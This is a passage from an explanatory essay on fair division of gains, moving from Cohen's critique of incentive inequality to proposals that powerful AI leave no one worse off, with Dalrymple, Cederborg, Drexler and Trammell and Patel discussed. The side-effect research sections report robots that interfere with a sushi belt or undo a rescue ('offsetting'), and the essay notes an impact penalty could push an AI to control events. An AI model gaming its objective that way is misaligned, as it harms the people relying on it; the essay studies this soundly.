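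Otsuka compares different tax rates to show that starting from equality doesn't by itself lead to this choice. Lower taxes encourage talented people to produce more but leave less for redistribution. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Taxes on high earners | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Average, if the groups are equally large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| High | 80 | 60 | 70 |
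| Moderate | 104 | 56 | 80 |
| Low | 108 | 51 | 79.5 |

Every row after the first is better for both groups than equality. Rawls favoured the second row, where the worse-off group does best. He imagined society moving gradually from equality towards lower taxes and stopping when a further step would hurt someone. Otsuka objects that society need not proceed in that order. It could move directly from equality to moderate taxes, since both groups would gain, and raising taxes from there would hurt the better-off group. Whichever row society reaches first then becomes a protected baseline, just as it does under the no-loser rule. Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but he bases it on how much better or worse off particular people could have been.

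G. A. Cohen, a philosopher at Oxford, attacked the argument from equality to inequality more fundamentally in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* (1995), though he wrote that even egalitarians had often found it irresistible. Suppose that A is more talented than B and each has 50 units. A will work harder, raising the total to 120, for a division of (65, 55). Both gain, so it seems irrational for B to insist on equality. Cohen replied that (60, 60) may also be possible, which would make both better off than (50, 50) and keep them equal. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (late entrant)* (2009) explains that, in Cohen's view, inequality is necessary only because the talented aren't willing to work harder without higher pay.

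Cohen also thought that the two stages conflict. If A's talent is morally arbitrary and gives A no claim to more than 50 units at the start, it is hard to see why the same talent should later justify A having 10 units more than B. He could grant that (65, 55) is better for B than (50, 50), and that a government might sensibly accept it if A won't work for less. But he denied that this made the inequality just.

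Cohen's Tanner lecture *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992) compares the argument for incentives to a kidnapper's. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that he will return the child only if the parents pay, so they should pay. The parents may find this a good reason to pay, but the kidnapper can't decently offer it as a justification, because he is the one who makes payment necessary. In Cohen's view, the talented are in a similar position when they tell the poor that high pay is necessary. The comparison is imperfect, because a kidnapper takes something that belongs to others, whereas a surgeon who works shorter hours withholds only her own labour.

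Fisher and McClennen reply that if (60, 60) is feasible, some unequal state, such as (70, 60), must be better for A and no worse for B. But this requires A to produce another 10 units in return for higher pay, and Cohen's example assumes that A would work just as hard at either rate of pay. With the total fixed at 120, (60, 60) is efficient because anything more for A has to come from B.

Barry had a different defence, based on freedom to choose an occupation. A government can't force A to do demanding work for equal pay without violating that freedom, so he thought (60, 60) was not available to a just society. But Cohen's proposal doesn't require force, because A could be free to refuse and still think it right to accept. Barry's defence is stronger as a limit on what the state may do than as a reason for A to demand more than B.

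How unequal (65, 55) really is depends on how hard the extra work is for A. If A would need 10 units to make up for the additional strain, A's real gain is 5 units, the same as B's. Nash's solution from (50, 50) would then give this division, and (60, 60) would leave A no better off than before. Cohen thought a measure of equality should count the burdens of work as well as income, so he would have little reason to object to (65, 55) in this case. If the extra work is no burden to A, or A enjoys it, the additional pay reflects only A's ability to withhold the work.

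## AI that may leave no one worse off than a world without it

In the example so far, A and B divide the gains from a trade reform. AI systems far more capable than people could bring much larger gains, but they could also let whoever controls them take what other people have. One proposed safeguard is to let such a system carry out only plans that leave everyone at least as well off as they would be in a world without it.

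### Dalrymple's proposal

In 2023 David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. He wanted to isolate a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any human, and use it only to produce plans for limited tasks over a limited period. Software would check each plan against a specification that people had written, and countries would negotiate the objectives.

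The thirteenth problem on the list is who should benefit. Dalrymple thinks plans should come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". They should be improvements both in the citizens' own judgment and from "a depersonalized well-being perspective". He adds the practical reason that engineers and governments need to feel good about the project and work together without hiding their goals.

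To find such a plan, he would let everyone with a stake submit their own models and specifications, and then search for the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the largest product of gains. The fallback would be a *random dictator*, a lottery that picks one person whose wishes are then carried out. Suppose A and B have 120 units to divide and each would take everything if picked. Each has an even chance of getting all 120 units or none, so the fallback is worth 60 units to each on average. The bargain also gives each of them 60, whatever A and B held before.

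Dalrymple later ruled out this reading in a reply to a commenter, explaining that the dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. If that world is (90, 10), A would pick (110, 10) and B would pick (90, 30), for an average of (100, 20). Nash's solution gives the same result when the fallback is present holdings, so the lottery no longer reduces A's advantage. It reduces it only slightly when an extra unit is worth less to a rich person. In the earlier example where A has 900 units, B has 10 and they share another 100, A gets about 64 of the new units with the lottery and about 65 without it.

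The words "as close as possible" make the proposal less strict than the no-loser rule, since a plan that harms a few people slightly might still qualify. But someone has to decide whether leaving one person 30 units worse off is closer to a Pareto improvement than leaving ten people 4 units worse off each. That requires comparing losses between people, which the Pareto criterion was supposed to avoid.

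Elsewhere on the list, Dalrymple proposed a separate penalty for plans that move the world away from the status quo, which he defined as the course of events if no powerful AI systems act. The penalty was meant to discourage the AI from seeking power, but it would also affect distribution because it applies to gains as well as losses. It would count against a move from (90, 10) to (100, 20), even though both people gain. Dalrymple saw that the penalty could also give an AI a reason to control events so that they matched the forecast status quo. He therefore suggested making the system treat human decisions as deeply uncertain, so that leaving people alone would be the surest way to keep divergence from the status quo small. One commenter asked how anyone would define divergence, since almost any useful action has unpredictable effects on the future.

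Dalrymple later launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an archived call for proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA sought social scientists and lawyers to work on how representative collective deliberation could govern such systems. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, ARIA explained that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and broaden its mathematical tools instead, because commercial AI had advanced so quickly. It now plans to demonstrate those tools in cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. Since the programme no longer invests in an AI of its own, item 13 matters mainly as an idea about how any powerful system should treat the people it affects.

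### Two people can rule out every plan

Dalrymple was answering a comment by Thomas Cederborg, who studies what would happen if developers succeeded in giving an AI the goal they intended. Cederborg had objected that an unrestricted lottery would let a few fanatics control the bargain. Suppose one person in a million wants the AI to hurt everyone else as much as possible, which would reduce each victim's welfare by a billion units. The fanatic has a one-in-a-million chance of winning the lottery, so this prospect lowers everyone else's fallback by 1,000 units. They would each concede up to that much to avoid the risk.

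In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg finds the same flaw in a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. In that version, each person has a delegate who negotiates as if a lottery would settle the vote. People who wish serious harm on others gain the most influence, because the others will give up more to stop them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested the procedure for one person undecided between moral theories. It seems safe there because moral theories, unlike some people, rarely call for hurting each other.

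Dalrymple's restriction removes this threat, since torture leaves its victims worse off than they would be without superintelligence. Cederborg accepted that but thought the restriction might leave the dictator with nothing to choose from. He imagined two people, Gregg and Jeff, who are both committed to punishing heretics but disagree about who the heretics are. Everyone is a heretic according to at least one of them. If the AI improves anyone's life, the world becomes worse for whichever man considers that person a heretic, and if it makes anyone's life worse, that person loses. So no plan is a Pareto improvement, even one that would benefit billions of people.

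Cederborg later argued that one fanatic and one heretic are enough to rule out an AI that leaves no one worse off. Bob, the fanatic, believes that an AI with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do so, and that a world whose fate depends on an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world without one. Dave is a heretic and doesn't want to be punished. The AI either punishes Dave or doesn't, so one of the two men ends up worse off than he would be without the AI.

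Cederborg concludes from this that the proposal is incoherent, but it would be more accurate to call it coherent and useless. The no-loser rule always permits the baseline, so in a world with one Bob and one Dave it amounts to a rule against building the AI. Markey-Towler reached a similar result for people who care about their relative standing.

### What it costs to satisfy a fanatic

A commenter on Cederborg's essay replied that people can often buy off a fanatic. In his example, nine heretics and one fanatic each have one cake, and a machine can make 20 more. A heretic's welfare is the number of cakes he gets minus the torture he suffers. The fanatic's welfare is the number of cakes he gets, plus any torture of heretics, minus the cakes that heretics get. If the fanatic gets 11 of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic's welfare rises by two (11 minus 9) and each heretic's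 rises by one.

The commenter admitted that this "isn't especially fair". The fanatic is a tenth of the population, yet any plan he can accept gives him at least half of the new cakes. How much he can demand depends on how strongly he resents other people's gains. Let k be the number of cakes he needs to make up for each cake that goes to a heretic. If the heretics receive h of the 20 cakes and the fanatic receives the rest, he is no worse off as long as 20 − h ≥ kh, so h can be at most 20 / (1 + k).

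| Cakes the fanatic needs for each one a heretic gets | Most the nine heretics can get in total | Least the fanatic must get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 |

The no-loser rule therefore rewards hostility. In this example, it even allows torture. If each heretic gets one cake and one unit of torture, and the fanatic gets the other 11 cakes, the heretics are no worse off than before and the fanatic gains 11 units.

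The same arithmetic shows when two fanatics block everything. Suppose Gregg gets x cakes and Jeff gets y, and each loses k units for every cake the other gets. Their gains are x − ky and y − kx, which add up to (1 − k)(x + y). If k is 1 or more, the sum can't be positive, so one of them loses or neither gains. Giving cakes to anyone else only makes the sum smaller. Gregg and Jeff therefore don't have to be beyond all compromise to block every plan. Each only has to mind other people's cakes at least as much as he enjoys his own. The commenter pointed out that the world's fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that most people are well below this threshold.

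Cederborg answered that cakes are the wrong model for some moral objections. Bob objects to who is deciding the fate of the world, and he would object however many cakes he received. The commenter at first thought there was only about a 20 per cent chance that such objections leave no Pareto improvements. He suggested that Bob's view might change after Bob had learned and reflected more, or that the AI might create a successor that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to do it. Cederborg replied that building such a successor would be another way of neglecting the duty. Reflection might change most people like Bob, but one who still objected would be enough to rule out a Pareto improvement. The commenter later agreed that Bob's objection rules out every plan if the baseline is a world with no superintelligence. He proposed measuring instead from a world where the AI exists but does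 nothing. Cederborg answered that someone might not mind an AI that never acts and still object to one that acts without punishing heretics, though the commenter found this less convincing.

His most persuasive example involves no hatred. Builders in ancient Egypt took the stones of a ruined temple and used them for a later temple, which is now also in ruins. Intef thinks a powerful AI has a duty to use those stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose thinks it has a duty to rebuild the newer one. Almost anyone else would happily accept either. But if each man thinks an AI that rebuilds the wrong temple, or neither, is worse than no AI, the two of them can block a cure for cancer.

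Nobody has shown that real people hold such views firmly enough, and many who express them would probably give way when faced with an actual choice. But a rule that gives eight billion people a veto on any grounds shouldn't depend on there being no exceptions. Ignoring only the people whom nobody can satisfy doesn't help much either. Cederborg expects that those who can only just be satisfied would then dominate the bargain, as in the last row of the table, where one man takes 19 of the 20 cakes.

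### Counting only a person's own life

A more thorough fix is to count only how each person's own life goes. The fanatic's resentment of other people's cakes then doesn't count, and all 20 cakes can go to the heretics. The example of A and B already assumes this. Dalrymple's "depersonalized well-being perspective" is similar, but he also wants plans to be improvements by people's own standards, so Bob could still object.

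The commenter suggested a milder fix, which would ignore only the wish that other people fare badly. Someone could still complain that Dave cracks his knuckles, but not that Dave is happy. This deals with Gregg and Jeff if all they want is for heretics to suffer, but not with Bob, whose complaint is about the AI, or with the dispute over the temple.

Counting only people's own lives would settle all of these cases, but it would also discard many concerns that most people think admirable. A mother's concern for her adult daughter would no longer count, though the daughter's own interests still would. Animals, forests and the wishes of the dead would have no such protection. If a plan would turn the last rainforest into farmland and make everyone slightly richer, the objections of people who care about the forest for its own sake would not count.

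The repair can even block a change that everybody wants. Suppose that A thinks the division (90, 10) is unjust and would prefer (60, 60). A loses 30 units if we count only the effects on A's own life, so the rule forbids the move. The obvious solution is to let people waive their protection, but then the AI has to consult their views about justice after all, at least when those views make them willing to accept a loss.

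It is also hard to say what counts as part of one person's life. A landlord's income comes from tenants, and an employer's authority consists of employees doing what they are told. If that income and authority count as parts of the landlord's and the employer's own lives, the rule protects their power over others. Cederborg prefers the remedy raised in the discussion of Critch's boundaries, which is to give each person a say over the AI goals that concern them. He considers this necessary but not sufficient for a safe AI, and admits that it leaves many borderline cases.

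### Three baselines from research on side effects

Whichever preferences count, the rule also needs an account of what the world would be like without the AI. Researchers have studied a smaller version of this problem in trying to stop AI systems from causing needless damage while they carry out a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduce a system's reward according to how far the world departs from a baseline:

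reward − β × (distance between the current state and the baseline state).

β sets how much disruption a task can justify. A robot should be willing to break eggs to make an omelette, but not to break a vase to save a few steps. The paper's preferred distance measures count the possibilities that an action closes off, not the welfare of particular people, and a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that no one loses, but the paper's work on baselines applies to a rule that would.

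The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when someone switched the system on. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The robot can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that when penalties for lost possibilities were measured from this baseline, the robot interfered by taking the sushi off the belt to keep things as they were.

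A second baseline, *inaction*, is what would have happened if the system had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But in another test the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The robot rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

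The third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, is what would have happened if the system had done nothing at its latest step. The rescued vase becomes part of the baseline, so the robot leaves it alone. The researchers project both possibilities into the future to catch delayed harm, such as putting a vase on a belt that will drop it later. With the better distance measures, this version avoided both kinds of bad behaviour in their tests.

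Measuring an AI's impact against what would happen if it did nothing from now on still fails in some cases. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), imagines a car that speeds up and then approaches a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Doing nothing now means driving on, so hitting the pedestrian is the default. The system was already penalised when it accelerated, and it would be penalised again for stopping. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a similar problem with a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing leads to a crash. They also defend some offsetting, since a robot that opens a door to go shopping should close it afterwards.

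A reader commenting on Krakovna's essay asked whether a baseline should reflect how good or bad the default outcome is. Krakovna replied that it is meant to show only "what happens by default", not what should happen. She uses it to separate what the system caused from what it didn't. Under the no-loser rule, each person is also entitled to keep what they would have by default, and nothing in the research on side effects supports that entitlement.

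### The ruler and the citizens

Suppose that a ruler holds 90 units and the citizens hold 10 between them. If an AI gave the citizens good advice about farming, the law and how to organise, they would produce more and refuse to pay the ruler's heaviest taxes, and each side would end up with 60. Without the AI, the citizens would overthrow the ruler in five years, and each side would end up with 50. If no one may be made worse off, the ruler can insist on keeping 90 when the baseline is the current distribution, but only 50 when it is the world without the AI.

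| Baseline | What the ruler can insist on |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 90 units permanently |
| The AI never acts | 90 units for five years, then 50 |
| The AI does nothing from now on | The same at first, but only 60 if it has already given the advice |
| A rival's AI ruins everyone | Nothing |

If the baseline is the starting state, the AI has to protect the ruler from the citizens as well as from its own effects. It would have a reason to stop the revolt, just as the robot had a reason to take away the sushi.

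If the baseline is a world where the AI never acts, the ruler keeps his advantage only as long as he would have without the AI. The AI may advise the citizens only after five years, when the advice would leave him with 60 units rather than 50. But the AI has to forecast when he will fall. If it thinks the revolt has only an even chance of success, his expected holding after five years is 70 units, and the advice remains forbidden. This baseline also creates a risk of offsetting. If the AI gives the advice early by mistake, it has a reason to put the ruler back in power, because he would still be in power in the baseline.

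Stepwise inaction avoids that, because once the citizens have the advice, (60, 60) is the new default. But stepwise inaction makes the length of the forecast even more important. Suppose the ruler asks the AI to install cameras that would make any revolt impossible. The citizens have 10 units the day before and 10 the day after, so no one loses if we compare only the next step. If we compare outcomes over ten years, the cameras leave the citizens 40 units worse off. Whatever the ruler gains from the AI without harming anyone also becomes part of his next baseline.

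The last row of the table applies if a rival would otherwise build a dangerous AI that leaves everyone with nothing. Compared with (0, 0), both (120, 0) and (0, 120) are Pareto improvements, so the rule protects neither the ruler nor the citizens. Dalrymple avoids this by using a baseline in which nobody's powerful AI acts. The ruler then keeps 90 units and the citizens keep 10, but this may be a world that no one can choose.

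*Non-obstruction*, an idea from the AI researcher Alex Turner, starts from what a person is able to achieve. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on doesn't reduce how well the person could pursue any of them. For every goal P in the set,

(value the person could achieve for P with the AI on) ≥ (value the person could achieve for P with the AI off).

Turner had in mind one person who isn't sure what they want. He offered the idea as a way to understand why people would want an AI they can correct, not as a rule for an AI to follow. Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse it formally in *Human Control*, alongside related ideas such as whether a system shuts down when it should.

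If we apply non-obstruction to a whole country, it favours whoever can already achieve the most. If a ruler can stay in power with the AI off, an AI that helps the citizens remove him obstructs his goal, but an AI that leaves removing him just as difficult doesn't obstruct theirs, because they couldn't remove him without it either. The existing imbalance of power therefore carries over, even if the AI gives equal attention to everybody's goals.

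A critic of non-obstruction objected to a similar effect among one person's goals. The rule ranks a gain of 1 for one goal and nothing for the rest above a loss of 1 for that goal and a gain of 10 for each of the others. He and Turner agreed that a small tolerance would help, such as requiring the AI to preserve only 98 per cent of what a person could achieve without it. The ruler could then lose up to 1.8 of his 90 units. Turner also chose to leave out unreasonable goals, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, because every AI obstructs it. That goal is close to Bob's complaint.

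### The case for a constraint

A safeguard that lets a ruler keep his citizens ignorant is hard to defend, but an AI that pursued an idea of justice without one could do much worse. Cederborg describes a group in which 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent. Any AI that always picks the option that wins every head-to-head vote would hurt them. Ordinary majorities rarely go that far, partly because the minority can resist and nobody wants a civil war over a mild preference, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that deterrent.

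Adding up everyone's welfare can go wrong as well. One method rescales each person's scores so that everyone's scores vary by the same amount across the options. If someone cares about only one option out of N and is indifferent among the rest, that option is worth about √N more to them than any other after rescaling. For a person who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half equally, the difference between a good option and a bad one is only 2. Eight billion such people together can lose at most 16 billion, so the single-minded person outweighs them all once there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg notes that the possible designs for a successor AI are extremely numerous, so a number this large is plausible.

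The no-loser rule would block both outcomes, provided that the baseline is a tolerable world and the AI can't buy people's acceptance of harm. It would also bind an owner certain of his own idea of justice, so if A owned the AI and thought B deserved nothing, B would still keep 10 units. People have often committed terrible acts for the sake of a better society, and an AI's designers could easily specify a better society incorrectly. A rule that limits how much anyone can lose also limits the damage from such a mistake.

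This is a good argument for guaranteeing everyone a minimum, but the minimum doesn't have to be what they hold now. A guarantee of 40 units each would rule out (120, 0) and allow (60, 60). In the ruler's case, the AI could protect his life, his freedom and a comfortable income without protecting his power to keep the citizens ignorant. He would lose 30 units, but nobody would have sacrificed him to an idea of justice in the way that makes the 51 per cent frightening.

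A defender of the stricter rule can answer that somebody has to set the minimum, and that whoever controls the AI might set it very low for people they dislike. At least the owner of the AI can't change present holdings by writing a different specification. The defender can also cite Dalrymple's practical point that governments may refuse to cooperate with a project that would take away their power, and that a ruler with an army can cause a lot of harm before he loses it. As with the payments to slave owners, this may be enough reason to make a concession, though it doesn't show that the ruler deserves one.

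The answer about present holdings is weaker if people know about the rule in advance. A ruler who expects an AI to protect whatever he holds on the day it starts has a strong incentive to seize as much as he can before then. Measuring from a world where the AI never acts doesn't remove this incentive, because he would still hold most of what he seized in that world.

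## AI abundance and bargaining from existing holdings

A ruler whose holdings would fall from 90 units to 60 has good reason to resist the AI that would cause the loss. He might resist less if the same AI could raise the total from 100 units to 100,000. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that growth on this scale would give even rivals a reason to settle for a reasonable share.

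### Drexler's thousandfold growth

Drexler (2018) presented the idea in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and refined it in a 2024 essay with the same title. He starts with two parties who share one unit of resources, so each can gain only what the other loses. He then compares 50 per cent growth with thousandfold growth, which he thinks advanced AI could bring within the period a single decision has to cover.

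Drexler measures each party's welfare by the logarithm of its resources. If both start with half a unit, his assumptions give the following figures.

| Growth of the total | Welfare gain from an equal share | Welfare gain from a 90 per cent share | What the other party has if one takes 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.15 units, down from 0.5 |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 100 units, up from 0.5 |

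Two parties start with equal wealth, and each one's utility is logarithmic in wealth. If total wealth grows by 50 per cent, a party that takes 90 per cent of the total gains more than twice as much utility as it would from an equal split, and the other party ends up much poorer than before. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, taking 90 per cent instead of half increases the party's utility gain by less than a tenth, and the other party still ends up 200 times richer than before.

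An attempt to take 90 per cent may also fail. Suppose failure leaves a party with only what it had at the start. With 50 per cent growth, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of failure exceeds 59 per cent. With thousandfold growth, it is not worth making if the chance of failure is even 8 per cent. Drexler adds that a conflict could destroy much more than the new wealth, which makes greed even less attractive.

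In this model the larger share is worth 0.59 more than the equal one in both rows. The difference looks small in the second row only because both gains are so large. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the logarithm is a crude guide. It gives a rise from $100,000 a year to $200,000 exactly the same weight as a rise from $100 million to $200 million, though most people would care far more about the first. If he is right, his argument is stronger than the table suggests.

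The argument also holds only if people make one decision about the whole expansion, as Drexler stresses. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings. If the parties bargain afresh at each one, starting from equal shares, trying for 90 per cent is worthwhile unless the chance of failure exceeds 46 per cent. They also have to believe in the growth before it arrives. In 2018 Drexler thought that governments could not yet discuss it seriously, so he wanted people to draft agreements in advance.

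### Starting from unequal shares

Suppose that A and B start with 90 and 10 units and the total grows to 100,000. If their shares stay the same, A ends up with 90,000 units and B with 10,000. If they divide the total equally instead, A's welfare gain is 8.5 per cent smaller than with unchanged shares. A therefore has little reason to oppose equal division.

B has little reason to fight for a larger share. If B can have 10,000 units without a struggle, holding out for 50,000 is a bad bet once the chance of losing the whole gain exceeds 19 per cent. Abundance makes both parties more willing to accept whatever division they expect, and people usually expect to keep their relative position. Drexler welcomes this outcome in his talk, saying that AI could end poverty "while preserving relative wealth", so that billionaires build starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

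Bargaining theory predicts a better outcome for B if neither party can get the growth without the other. With a fallback of (90, 10) and logarithmic utility, Nash's solution gives A 80 per cent of the total after 50 per cent growth, but only 57 per cent after thousandfold growth. The original holdings affect the bargain less in the second case because they are much smaller relative to the total.

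The result is very different if A owns the AI and can use it without B. Suppose A could reach 90,000 units alone and B would stay at 10. Nash's solution then leaves B with about 1,700 of the 100,000 units. B is still about 170 times richer than before, but A's share has risen from 90 per cent to more than 98 per cent. Drexler's argument gives little indication of which of these fallbacks to expect.

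### Thousandfold growth and the largest fortune

Equal division leaves nobody worse off only if the total grows by a factor of at least the ratio of the largest holding to the average. Suppose, in round figures, that private wealth worldwide is $500 trillion, the world has 8 billion people and the largest fortune is $500 billion. The average holding is then $62,500, so the total would have to grow eight-million-fold.

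After Drexler's thousandfold growth, dividing wealth equally would leave nobody worse off only if nobody now held more than $62.5 million. The richest person would lose more than 99.9 per cent of their present fortune. Equal division would still make some people worse off if each of the assumed figures were wrong by a factor of ten.

Exact equality is a misleading target, though. After thousandfold growth, today's wealth would be only 0.1 per cent of the total. Everyone could keep their present wealth and receive an equal share of the rest, about $62.4 million each. The richest person would still have $500 billion, but that would be one millionth of the world's wealth instead of one thousandth. The *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), would fall to a thousandth of its present value.

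The no-loser rule would allow near-equality if the baseline is today's holdings. It would also allow everybody's wealth to grow a thousandfold, which would give the richest person $500 trillion and leave the Gini coefficient unchanged. Sharing the returns from AI counts as a loss to its owners if the baseline is a future in which they collect those returns, but not if the baseline is a world without AI.

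### Comfort, power and scarce goods

Abundance makes it very cheap to give everyone a comfortable life. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculate that an income of $40,000 a year for every person would take 5 per cent of world output once the economy had grown by a factor of 50 to 75. They conclude that in such a world it matters most that the people in control are not completely selfish. A very rich state could end poverty everywhere by giving away 0.1 per cent of its income, and giving 10 per cent might not add much.

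They also offer a reason for sharing that doesn't depend on what anyone owns. Developing superintelligent AI may endanger everybody, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it. Since she bears part of the risk, fairness requires giving her part of the benefit. This gives B a claim against A even if B contributed nothing to the AI and could do nothing to stop it.

Some goods stay scarce however rich people become. Suppose that there are only 100 metres of beachfront, and A and B each spend a tenth of their wealth on it. When A has 90 units and B has 10 (90, 10), B gets 10 metres. At (90,000, 10,000), the price is a thousand times higher and B still gets 10 metres. If B instead ends up with 1,700 units out of 100,000, B is 170 times richer but gets less than 2 metres. If all the growth went to A, B would still have 10 units but would get only one centimetre, so the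 change would not be a Pareto improvement.

Power raises a similar difficulty, because it often depends on having more than someone else. If A and B compete to influence a legislature, B gains no influence when both can spend a thousand times as much. Drexler thinks growth makes a concern for status easier to satisfy, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". He also maintains that purely defensive technology could keep people safe from much richer neighbours, though he says this needs further study. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without public support. If A controlled such a regime and B had no adequate defence, B's comfort would last only as long as A allowed it.

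### Would AI lock in present ownership?

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that most of the growth would go to people who are already rich. They take their model from Thomas Piketty, who held that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between about 20 and 40 per cent.

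If robots can do the work, extra capital no longer needs workers to operate it. Its returns hold up as it accumulates, and its share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Income then becomes about as unequal as the ownership of capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth.

Even a Gini coefficient of 0.75 may be too low. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to making computers or robots. Company shares are more useful to own, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well above 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. The highest income Gini recorded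 for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

They expect it to keep rising because the rich will probably continue to save more and earn more. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Even a small difference in returns can greatly increase inequality over time. Suppose A's 90 units grow by 10 per cent a year and B's 10 units by 8 per cent. After 50 years B is 47 times richer, but B's share of the total has fallen from 10 per cent to about 4. After a century it is below 2 per cent. If welfare depends only on one's own holdings, each year is a Pareto improvement on the year before.

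In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people often leave key assumptions unstated in economic arguments about the future of AI. One assumption here is that courts will keep enforcing today's property titles. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that property law would stay stable if AI did everything. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay predicts that AIs will end up owning the capital, because they will understand new kinds of assets better than human investors can.

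The transition could also change who is richest. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish *concentration*, in which wealth becomes more unequal, from *permutation*, in which different people become rich. Fast technological change might reward a few lucky gamblers and ruin established investors before they can adjust. Bostrom and colleagues treat both concentration and permutation as reasons to value continuity, at least for people who think such shifts unjust or expect to lose from them. The possibility of permutation is compatible with Trammell and Patel's view, since wealth could change hands before the distribution locks in, but it weakens any claim that today's particular billionaires will own the wealth of the future.

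Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines their claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that such a tax is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The second claim doesn't follow automatically from the first. Trammell and Patel accept that a progressive consumption tax could equalise what people have to spend, although ownership of capital, and the power that comes with it, would remain concentrated.

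With AI abundance, redistribution could do less harm than it does today, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But capital moves easily to low-tax countries, and higher returns would speed up the shift. If returns are 5 per cent a year, investors who put all their new investment into a low-tax country need about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one, compared with a year or less if returns are 100 per cent.

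### When the winners can afford to pay

In 2017, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined when technology that replaces workers can leave everyone better off. They identified two ways it redistributes income. Innovators earn profits from their inventions, and changes in wages and other prices move income between workers and the owners of land, machines and other resources. If a government can redistribute without cost, the winners can always compensate the workers because total output has grown, but if redistribution wastes too much, some people must end up worse off.

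A small model shows where the limit lies. Suppose workers earn 60 units and owners 40. AI raises the total to 130 but cuts wages to 20, so the owners have 110. The workers have lost L = 40 and the owners have gained G = 70. If a fraction λ of every payment is lost in transfer, the owners must give up L/(1 − λ) to restore the workers' income. They can afford this only if

λ ≤ 1 − L/G.

In this example, the limit on losses in transfer is 43 per cent of each payment. If AI raises the total only to 105, the owners gain 45 and the limit is 11 per cent. Compensation is therefore hardest when a technology replaces many workers but adds little to the total. With thousandfold growth, more than 99.9 per cent of each payment could be lost in transfer and the owners could still replace every wage in full.

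Korinek and Stiglitz also showed how a government might avoid most of the waste by taxing the windfall that owners of land and other fixed resources receive when AI makes those resources more valuable. Such a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. Trammell and Patel object that natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income, so taxing them can't do much to limit inequality. The tax could still compensate the losers, because after thousandfold growth, 5 per cent of world income would be 50 times the world's entire income today.

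The problem is harder to solve between countries, because no government can collect the tax. Poor countries have grown quickly by combining imported equipment with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel credit Korinek and Stiglitz, in later work, with the point that this kind of growth ends when machines can replace the labour. To a first approximation, each country's income per person then stays proportional to its starting capital per person. A country with few machines would depend on the generosity of other countries, or on having something those countries want.

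### AI agents that bargain over side effects

AI might also help people without much capital defend their interests. In the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others in an instant. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from Coase's argument that people could settle conflicts over pollution or noise by private deals if making deals cost nothing.

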